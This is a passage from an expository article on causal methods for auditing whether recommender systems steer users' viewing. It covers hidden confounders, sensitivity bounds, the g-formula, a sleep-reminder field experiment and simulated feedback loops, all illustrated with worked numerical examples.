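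When the log omits a hidden state, no fixed length of history is enough. Shi and colleagues use a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and listening for it indicates the correct door 70% of the time. Every sound adds evidence about where the tiger is, so no fixed number of past sounds makes the rest of the history irrelevant. In most of their simulations, at the 10% significance level, the test rejected the assumption well over half the time. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, false rejections fell to about the expected rate. A person's interest in baking is also hidden, and each click is imperfect evidence of it. An analyst who keeps adding weeks of history and still gets rejections should suspect a hidden state.

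For an auditor, though, passing the test is much less informative than failing it. In the three-week log of the sourdough example, $x_2$ and $u_2$ determine $x_1$ exactly. Adding $x_1$ cannot improve any prediction, so no test of this kind could detect the habit. (The proof that the test works also assumes that actions depend only on the current state, which a recommender with memory violates unless its earlier action is part of that state.)

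Confounding can even leave the data perfectly Markovian. Suppose a recommender without memory follows $u_t = 0.8\,x_t + n_t$, where $n_t$ is fresh news each week that the auditor doesn't observe, and the news also adds $0.1\,n_t$ to the next week's viewing. Since $n_t = u_t - 0.8\,x_t$, viewing follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.2\,u_t + 0.1\,n_t + \xi_{t+1} = 0.42\,x_t + 0.3\,u_t + \xi_{t+1}.$$

Older weeks don't improve this prediction, so the log would pass the test, but the estimate would be 0.3 instead of 0.2. The test checks whether the log is sufficient for prediction, but an auditor needs it to be sufficient for comparing users who got different recommendations.

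### Hidden states and proxies

If the missing factor can't be logged, an analyst can try to infer it. In *On counterfactual inference with unobserved confounding*, Shah, Dwivedi and colleagues (2022) use the example of a recommender whose users have unrecorded energy levels. The researchers want to estimate what each user's average engagement would have been under a different sequence of products, with the user's recorded and unrecorded characteristics unchanged. This is harder than estimating an average effect across users, because the log has only one history per person.

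Shah and colleagues say that nobody can answer such a question without assumptions about structure. They assume that the data follow an exponential-family model, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal. According to Cheng and colleagues, this implicitly assumes overlap. The approach therefore addresses hidden energy levels only in a feed that varies its choices rather than following a fixed rule.

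An older approach is to look for traces of the hidden factor in the rest of the log. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) models which items each user has come across, uses that model to estimate a substitute for the missing common causes, and adjusts for it when predicting ratings. It predicted ratings better than existing methods on shopping and film data. A general fondness for cooking would leave the traces this method needs, since it affects exposure to hundreds of items, but Marta's oven might not, because it affected only one subject for a few weeks.

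The more recent *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) states its conditions more explicitly. It divides preferences into a stable part and a part that varies with an unobserved environment, and examines what the log can establish about each. It assumes that the environment shapes preferences in the same way when conditions change, and that only the mix of users differs. That assumption suits a service entering a new market, but not an audit of steering, which has to test whether the platform changes how preferences form.

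A direct proxy is often more practical than an inferred state. The auditor might survey users about their hobbies, or count the baking sites in their browsing histories. But measurement error limits how much bias this removes. If the proxy in the table's stable-interest example is half interest and half noise, adjusting for it lowers the estimate from 0.34 to about 0.29, which removes only 40% of the bias. With two proxies whose errors are unrelated, the auditor can use one to correct for the noise in the other, but can't confirm from the log that the errors are unrelated.

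### Bounds instead of a single number

An auditor who can't rule out a hidden factor can still assume a limit on its strength and report the range of effects consistent with that limit. In the sourdough example, the true one-step effect is $0.45 - 2.5c$, where $c$ is the direct effect of viewing two weeks ago. If the auditor is confident that $c$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the effect is between 0.20 and 0.70, so recommendations increase viewing. If $c$ could be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, the range is −0.05 to 0.95, and the auditor can't tell whether recommendations increase or decrease viewing.

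*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which describes a use of this approach at Booking.com, explains that such analyses usually vary how strongly the hidden factor affects who gets the treatment and how strongly it affects the outcome. The difficult part is choosing limits for these effects. *PUID* (2026) criticizes earlier recommender research for applying one limit to all users and items. The platform's choices for a user with a sparse profile may depend heavily on facts outside the data, while the data contain most of the relevant facts for a user with a detailed profile. A single limit would then be too tight for the first user and too loose for the second.

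Bounds work less well when decisions are repeated. Namkoong and colleagues measure hidden confounding by a number $\Gamma$. Among people with the same recorded history, the hidden factor can multiply the odds of one action over another by at most $\Gamma$. In their example, half of all people have a hidden trait. The outcome is 1 for people with the trait and 0 for everyone else, and the actions have no effect on it.

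If $\Gamma = 1.5$ for a baking shelf, people with the trait see the shelf with probability 0.55 each week and people without it with probability 0.45, a small difference. After one week, 55% of those who saw the shelf have the trait, against 45% of those who didn't. After ten weeks, 88% of people who saw it every time have the trait, against 12% of people who never saw it. An analyst would conclude that ten weeks of the shelf raised the outcome by about 77 percentage points, when it had no effect. A larger log would make the analyst more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

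Namkoong and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases where unrecorded facts affect only one decision. Their main example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on conditions that were not recorded, but later treatment follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulation with $\Gamma = 5$, their bounds could still identify the better of two treatment policies, and they would have worked up to $\Gamma = 5.6$. A cruder bound stopped working at $\Gamma = 1.75$.

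Few recommenders fit this pattern, because a hidden factor such as an interest in baking can affect every homepage the user sees. The one-decision model would suit a one-time event, for example if an editor chose by hand which users got a promotion one week and the platform then returned to recommendations based only on logged facts.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow hidden factors to affect every decision over an unlimited period. Their bounds on a policy's long-run average value are sharp, meaning every value between them comes from some system that fits both the data and the assumptions. Narrowing the range would therefore require further assumptions.

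To get these bounds, Kallus and Zhou have to assume that past actions don't influence the hidden factor. The factor can be a fixed trait, such as a person's income or attitude to risk, or something drawn anew each period. They admit that this assumption may appear strong but consider it necessary, because without it the bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative", or infinitely conservative over an unlimited period. The assumption excludes the most important case for a study of steering, where recommendations change people's tastes, because taste is then a hidden factor that past actions influence.

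### Changed taste or changed menu

Tastes are the hardest hidden state to deal with because they drive later choices, may respond to the recommender, and do not appear in any log. An analyst sees only what people chose from what the platform offered.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to infer users' preferences by training a neural network on past menus and choices. For each user and step, the network outputs possible preferences and their probabilities. A fixed formula called a choice model uses these and the next menu to predict what the user will pick. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones, so the inferred preferences are whatever best explains the choices. To see what a new recommender would do, the researchers let it offer menus to the trained model, which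 simulates the user's choices and updates the preferences at each step.

The data came from 10,000 simulated users over ten steps each, because testing the method required knowing their true preferences. These users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy. On histories the network hadn't seen, its estimates were nearly as good as those of a method that knew exactly how preferences changed. The network also reproduced how preferences would drift under a random recommender, which the researchers used as a stand-in for having no recommender.

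The trained model was less accurate about the recommender that shifted preferences most, which used reinforcement learning to maximize long-run engagement. The items users chose under this recommender were worth 7.49 by the preferences they ended up with, but −0.08 by the preferences they started with. The model estimated these values at 5.58 and 1.28, so it detected only a little over half of the gap. It still ranked this recommender below one trained to avoid large shifts, which would be enough for a platform choosing between the two.

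Everything depends on the choice model, which Carroll and colleagues assume is known. They call this "almost a necessity", because the standard algorithm for learning a hidden state and a choice model together would need to know how many dimensions the state has and would assume that it changes in a linear way. A small example shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose half of the videos on a user's homepage are about baking, and half of the user's clicks go to them. A month later, baking makes up three quarters of the homepage and nine tenths of the clicks. Write the odds of clicking on baking as

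$$\text{click odds} = (\text{menu odds})^k \times e^{\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the taste for baking and $k$ describes how strongly clicks respond to the mix on the screen. The menu odds have risen from 1 to 3 and the click odds from 1 to 9.

| Choice model | Taste at the start | Taste a month later |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$: clicks follow the mix in proportion | 0 | 1.1 |
| $k = 2$: a dominant subject attracts extra attention | 0 | 0 |

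Under the first model, the user has developed a taste for baking, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3. Under the second, the user's taste hasn't changed and the fuller menu alone explains the clicks. The menus and clicks are the same in both cases. The difference matters because a change in taste might not be as easy to reverse as a change in the menu.

Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong choice model tended to predict clicks less well, so an analyst could try several models and keep the one that predicts best. This works only if the log contains situations in which the models make different predictions, which random variation in the recommendations would supply. If the platform randomly gave similar users different shares of baking in the same week, their tastes would be the same on average, and the analyst could estimate $k$ from the difference in their clicks.

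The analyst also needs to know which items users could choose from. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a personalized news service, examined 11,440 clicks for which a recommendation list from the same day existed. Only 11.29% were on an article from that list. Readers had reached the rest in some other way, so the recorded lists covered a small part of what they had chosen from. Some logs are worse, including the Yandex.Music log, which leaves out tracks that listeners ignored.

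Extra measurements can sometimes separate explanations that clicks alone can't. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model in which a person choosing between two options gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. In this model, someone whose preference is half as strong as another person's and whose threshold is twice as high makes the same choices but takes about four times as long. If the threshold is unknown, choices alone therefore don't reveal the average preference, but adding response times does. It's unclear whether this carries over to feeds, because the time before a click on a crowded homepage also includes scrolling, reading and distraction.

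Most methods for learning tastes from logs still don't model how those tastes change. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) uses how often streaming users have chosen a genre to estimate how much they like it, and reports how certain each estimate is. It lists preferences that change over time as something for future models to include.

Field data can support one explanation over another even when they don't measure taste directly. In the sleep-campaign experiment, Luo and colleagues examined 38 categories of content to find out whether viewers had become fonder of celebrity videos or had just been getting more of them. Celebrity-related categories took up a larger share of recommendations, but viewers did not become correspondingly more likely to respond when shown a video from those categories. If habit were the cause, viewers should have repeated what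 they already watched, and the mix of categories in their feeds should not have changed in this pattern. The largest relative increases in recommended celebrity content, 1.13% and 1.71%, were among people whose feeds had previously contained a moderate amount of it. Luo and colleagues say this makes explanations based purely on users less plausible. A change in recommendations explains their data better, though some viewers' tastes may have changed as well.

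## Whether a one-step effect shows lasting steering

Most of the methods described so far estimate how this week's recommendations change next week's viewing. Regulators usually want to know what months of one kind of recommendation do to people, or whether a short campaign has effects after it ends. A correct one-step estimate doesn't settle either question.

### One system, three answers

Suppose the platform adds one unit of baking recommendations in week 1. The consumption equation contains the term $0.2\,u_{t-1}$, so the one-step effect is a 0.2 increase in viewing in week 2.

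Now suppose the platform keeps recommendations one unit higher every week, whatever the user watches. Viewing rises by 0.2 at first. A week later, half of that carries over and the new recommendations add another 0.2, which makes 0.3. The next two weeks bring 0.35 and 0.375. The rise levels off at the value $s$ that reproduces itself from week to week:

$$s = 0.5\,s + 0.2, \qquad s = \frac{0.2}{1-0.5} = 0.4.$$

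This 0.4 is the sustained effect.

One extra unit of recommendation can have a much larger total effect if the platform keeps reacting to it. The table shows the effect of adding one unit in week 1. In the middle column, later recommendations stay as they would have been without the extra unit. In the last column, the recommender follows its usual rule, so later recommendations depend on both the extra unit and the extra viewing.

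| Week | Extra viewing, no further reaction | Extra viewing, platform reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.196 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.173 |
| All weeks together | 0.40 | 2.22 |

To get the total in the last column, let $X$ be all the extra viewing and $U$ all the extra recommendations, including the original unit. Adding up each equation over every week gives

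$$X = 0.5X + 0.2U, \qquad U = 1 + 0.8X + 0.5U.$$

The first equation gives $X = 0.4U$ and the second gives $U = 2 + 1.6X$, so $X = 0.8/0.36 \approx 2.22$ and $U \approx 5.56$. The recommender's reactions therefore account for more than four fifths of the extra recommendations.

Without those reactions, the total is 0.4, the same as the sustained effect. The two match because, after many weeks of a sustained push, a user's viewing contains what is left of every earlier week's unit, and the middle column lists those remainders.

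The same arithmetic gives different results for two policies that are easy to confuse. If the platform holds recommendations at one unit above normal, viewing ends up 0.4 higher. If it adds one unit each week to whatever its rule produces, recommendations rise to 5.56 above normal and viewing ends up 2.22 higher.

The one-step effect by itself determines neither of the longer-run figures. Both also depend on persistence:

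| Persistence | One-step effect | Sustained effect | Total after one push, platform reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 2.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

At a persistence of 0.68 or more, the total grows without limit because the loop replaces interest at least as fast as it fades. Users have limited time, so a linear model can't describe them for long in that range.

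An auditor who accepts the assumptions of Cheng and colleagues can estimate persistence from the same log as the one-step effect, and use the two to calculate the sustained effect. This calculation assumes that people respond in the tenth week as they did in the first. If each unit of recommendation also adds 0.1 units of viewing directly two weeks later, because it slowly builds an interest that no log records, the sustained effect is 0.6. If people tire of the subject instead, and the delayed effect is −0.1, the sustained effect is 0.2. An auditor who randomized recommendations by coin toss for one week would correctly estimate a one-step effect of 0.2 in both cases, but would predict a sustained effect of 0.4 in both, even with the true persistence.

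### Why one regression cannot handle a sequence

Suppose the auditor wants to know how much higher week 3's viewing would be if the platform had added one unit in both week 1 and week 2. The week 2 unit adds 0.2 to week 3's viewing. The week 1 unit adds 0.2 to week 2's viewing, and half of that carries over, which adds 0.1 to week 3's. The correct answer is therefore 0.3.

Regressing $x_3$ on $u_1$ and $u_2$ gives coefficients of about −0.31 and 0.83, which add up to 0.51. This is too high because the recommender responds to week 2's viewing, which also carries over to week 3. The obvious repair is to put $x_2$ into the regression. That removes the confounding, but the coefficient on $u_1$ becomes zero and the sum falls to 0.2. Week 1's recommendations affect week 3 only by changing week 2's viewing, and the regression now holds that viewing fixed. (To fit this regression at all, the platform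 would have to add a little randomness to its recommendations, since $x_2$ and $u_1$ otherwise determine $u_2$ exactly.)

Viewing in week 2 is both a result of earlier recommendations and a cause of later ones, so a regression estimate of the recommendations' lasting effect is biased whether or not it controls for that viewing.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that holding such a variable fixed can also create a false association. Suppose the platform sets week 1's recommendations by coin toss and makes none in week 2. Each user has a hidden liking for baking, $w$, with variance 1:

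$$x_2 = 0.2\,u_1 + w + \xi_2, \qquad x_3 = 0.5\,x_2 + 0.3\,w + \xi_3.$$

The true effect of $u_1$ on $x_3$ is 0.1, but a regression of $x_3$ on $x_2$ and $u_1$ gives $u_1$ a coefficient of −0.03, which wrongly suggests that the recommendations reduced watching. Among users who watched the same amount in week 2, those who had seen more baking recommendations tended to like baking less, because the recommendations accounted for more of their watching. Their weaker liking then lowered how much they watched in week 3.

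### The g-formula

Studies of people exposed to a hazard at work over many years face the same difficulty. Exposure can make workers ill, and ill workers leave, which ends their exposure. The people with the longest exposure are then the ones who stayed healthy, so the hazard looks safer than it is. Robins (1986) worked out a solution in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* and applied it to this "healthy worker survivor effect".

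His g-formula, written here for two weeks of recommendations, is

$$E[x_3 \mid do(u_1,u_2)] = \iint E[x_3 \mid x_1,u_1,x_2,u_2]\;p(x_2 \mid x_1,u_1)\;p(x_1)\;dx_2\,dx_1.$$

It amounts to a simulation in time order:

1. Start with the users' actual viewing in week 1.
2. Set week 1's recommendations to the chosen value and work out the distribution of week 2's viewing that follows from it.
3. Set week 2's recommendations to the chosen value and average week 3's viewing over that distribution.

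The formula still compares users with the same week 2 viewing, which adjusts for the confounding. But it lets that viewing change in response to week 1's recommendations, whereas the regression held it fixed.

In the running system, the Markov assumption lets the auditor drop the older history from the first term, leaving $0.5\,x_2 + 0.2\,u_2$. Average viewing in week 2 is $0.5\,x_1 + 0.2\,u_1$. Substituting one into the other, and using the fact that $x_1$ averages zero, gives

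$$E[x_3 \mid do(u_1,u_2)] = 0.1\,u_1 + 0.2\,u_2,$$

so one extra unit in both weeks adds 0.3. Repeating the step for $K$ weeks gives $0.4\,(1-0.5^K)$, which approaches the sustained effect of 0.4.

The g-formula also gives the true effect in the hidden-liking example. The regression there predicts week 3's viewing as $0.65\,x_2 - 0.03\,u_1$, and $u_1$ raises $x_2$ by 0.2, so the estimated effect is $0.65 \times 0.2 - 0.03 = 0.10$. The hidden taste affects viewing every week, but it doesn't bias the estimate because it influences the recommendations only through what the log records.

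In addition to this main condition, overlap must hold every week. A recommender without randomness violates overlap once the auditor adjusts for the full history. The auditor then has to adjust for less of the history and rely on the Markov assumption, so hidden tastes become a problem again.

Software for the g-formula can also simulate rules that respond to the user. *gfoRmula*, which presents a package for the programming language R, calls these "dynamic" interventions, as opposed to "static" ones. Holding recommendations one unit higher is static and gives 0.4, while adding a unit to the recommender's usual rule is dynamic and gives 2.22. The auditor can use the same model of the users for both calculations but needs the recommender's rule for the second.

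Errors in that model grow as the simulation runs. If the auditor estimates persistence at 0.55 instead of 0.5, the estimated sustained effect is 11% too high, at 0.44, and the estimated total after a single push, with the platform reacting, is 38% too high, at 3.08. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes a worse weakness, the "null paradox", in which the estimated formula can indicate an effect where none exists. This led Robins to develop other methods. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000) presents one that weights people by the inverse probability of the treatments they received. It doesn't need a model of how viewing develops, but the weights grow with the number of weeks.

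### The sleep reminders, week by week

The sleep-reminder experiment provides direct evidence about how long an effect lasts, because Luo and colleagues followed users for eight weeks after the boost ended. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. The late-night ranking boost stopped once a clip had appeared in a user's feed, so nobody received more than one boosted clip.

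Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group. In the treatment group, 18.48% saw a reminder clip, compared with 2.26% of the control group. The campaign-week increases of 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in total use are averages across the whole treatment group, most of whom never saw a clip. For people who saw one because of the boost, the implied increases are about 93% in late-night use and 13.5% in total use.

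| Weeks after the campaign | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (campaign) | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 2 | +6.1% | +0.8% |
| 3 | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 5 | +4.4% | +0.9% |
| 6 | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 7 | +4.2% | Not significant |
| 8 | +3.6% | Not significant |

The campaign-week figures differ slightly from those above because this analysis uses one record per user per week instead of one per day. The late-night effect is statistically significant at the 1% level in every week. The evidence on total use is weaker because three of the six later increases are significant only at the 10% level.

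Two checks support the design. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, the groups saw the clips equally often and used the app the same amount. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking system doesn't control, didn't change in any week.

Even so, it is surprising that one short clip asking people to go to bed would nearly double late-night use among those it reached. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their effects appear unusually large for such a small change to the feed. The message may have worked as intended on some people. Among those who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was slightly lower in the treatment group, though this result was marginally significant.

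### Did the recommender learn, or did the users change?

Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to a recommender that learned from people's responses to the clips. In their model, $m_0$ is the recommender's current estimate of the ideal share of celebrity videos for a user, and $\theta$ is the true one. New data move the estimate to

$$m = (1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,\theta,$$

where $\omega$ is larger when the data are more informative. The platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves far enough to justify the cost. Suppose the true share is 10%, the estimate is 4%, and the threshold is one percentage point. Ordinary viewing with $\omega = 0.1$ moves the estimate to 4.6%, and the feed stays as it was. A campaign that raises $\omega$ to 0.3 moves the estimate to 5.8%, and the feed changes. It stays changed after the campaign ends.

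The category data partly fit this account. Recommendations shifted towards categories linked to celebrity videos (p < 0.001), but viewers' responses showed no significant relationship to that link (p = 0.23). They should have if the clips had worked as advertising. People became more likely to watch what the platform recommended in almost every category, so Luo and colleagues think the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each one. They can't exclude the possibility that the clips made people fonder of the platform in general, but the flat figures for live streams are evidence against this.

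Other details fit less well. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose only 1.46% during the campaign and 0.58% over the next eight weeks, while the share for games rose almost 4% in both periods. People awake at 3 a.m. may watch more gaming videos, so the change in when people watched could explain some of the change in what was recommended. Celebrity recommendations rose most among people with moderate earlier exposure, but this is also weak evidence because the differences between exposure groups were not statistically significant.

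The slow fading of the effect doesn't show that the recommender crossed a threshold. Between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign, the late-night effect shrank by about 9% a week. In the running system, the effect of a single push eventually shrinks by about 13% a week, although the recommender's rule never changes. A platform that didn't react could produce the same 9% weekly decline if its users kept 91% of a new habit from one week to the next.

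A single randomization measures the whole effect of a temporary boost, including everything the platform does afterwards. Finding how much of that effect comes from users and how much from the recommender would take a second randomization. After the campaign, the platform could randomly split the treatment group in two, let the feed respond as usual for the first half, and show the second half what it would have shown them without the campaign. In the running example, the extra viewing in week 4 would be 0.219 in the first half and 0.050 in the second.

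### Why an ordinary A/B test can miss the effect

Many A/B tests end too early to capture the full effect. In the running system, a test that stops one week after a single push records 0.2 of the eventual 2.22 units, or 9%. A four-week test would record 38%, and an eight-week test 64%. Luo and colleagues warn that short tests can miss slower effects that matter more. If late-night use would have been about the same each week without the campaign, roughly three quarters of the extra use they measured came after the campaign ended.

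Shared training causes a different error, which a longer test doesn't fix. Suppose the recommender in the running example responds to the average viewing of all users instead of each person's own, and the platform gives one extra unit of recommendation to a random 10% of users. Over all the following weeks, the treated users watch 0.94 extra units each and the control group 0.14, a difference of 0.80. If the platform gave everyone the extra recommendation, each user would watch 2.22 extra units.

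Treating fewer people doesn't help. It keeps the control group closer to normal, but the treated users also receive less of the response that a full launch would trigger. The difference between the groups is 0.80 whatever share of users gets the push, because both groups receive the same response and it cancels out.

Luo and colleagues consider this kind of interference in their own experiment. Data from treated users could have changed the shared parts of the model, and clips that became popular with them could have risen in everyone's rankings. They expect the influence on the control group to be small for several reasons:

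- the campaign treated only 10% of users and barely changed their feeds;
- the platform updates its models in batches, not continuously;
- each person's feed depends mainly on that person's own history.

They also argue that any spillover would have made the groups more alike, so their estimates are lower bounds. That is plausible if people in the control group also enjoyed the additional celebrity videos. If the shared model moved them towards videos that suited them less, their use would have fallen and the measured effect would be too large.

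A platform may also change its recommender after a test. If engineers raise the recommender's response to viewing from 0.8 to 1.0, the one-step effect stays at 0.2, but the total after a single push rises from 2.22 to 4. Even a long, careful test of the old version would therefore give the wrong total for the new one.

### Simulated loops

Simulations can cover years of simulated time, and researchers can repeat them with the recommender switched off, but the results depend on the rules researchers give the simulated users.

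*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user consumed one item they had not consumed before. The choice depended on the user's taste and on how high the recommender had ranked the item. To measure how similar users' consumption became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one of them had consumed. They then compared the result with the same figure under a recommender that was given everyone's true tastes.

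When a recommender trained only once, paired users became slightly more alike and then returned to the level of similarity seen under an ideal recommender. When it retrained at each of 90 steps, every method except random recommendation made paired users more alike than the ideal recommender did, without a matching gain in how much they valued what they consumed. Users who got the least value tended to be the ones who had become most like their partner. Tastes were fixed throughout, so only behaviour changed. Growing similarity in a real log is therefore not evidence that people's tastes have converged.

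A simple model may treat users as too similar even when its data are unbiased, so comparing it with an ideal recommender doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback loop. Krauth and colleagues therefore compared a model that learned from responses to its own recommendations with the same model trained on randomly chosen items. They measured similarity as the average overlap in recommendations across all pairs of users. The feedback loop made recommendations more alike in a simulation based on film ratings, but in a version of the earlier study's environment, the model trained on random data produced more similarity than the one in the loop. Much of the similarity in that environment came from the model or the amount of data, and feedback reduced it.

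Krauth and colleagues also tested a correction based on inverse-probability weighting, which reduced the similarity and improved predictions in the film simulation. When a rule against repeating items makes some probabilities zero, the correction assumes that people respond to an item the same way at every step. That assumption rules out the kind of lasting change researchers look for when they study steering.

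*The Diversity Paradox revisited* started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. It then simulated two years with eight recommenders, each retrained every month. A simulated user picked from the recommender's top 20 items with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose from a mix of generally popular items, items they had often consumed before, and unfamiliar ones. The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few.

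At the end of the two years, individual users' consumption was generally more varied at high adoption rates, especially on Last.fm. On Amazon, overall demand was also more concentrated at these rates. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. Within each simulation, however, individual users' consumption became less varied month after month. The paper concludes that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

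That conclusion doesn't follow from a decline over time. Individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so recommendations can't have caused the decline in that case. A likelier cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of its candidates from what the user has already consumed most. The causal effect of the recommender is the difference in diversity between adoption rates at the same date, a comparison the paper sets aside. The same distinction between trend and effect applies to Marta's viewing, which fell from 1 to 0.52 in three weeks but would have fallen to 0.25 without recommendations.
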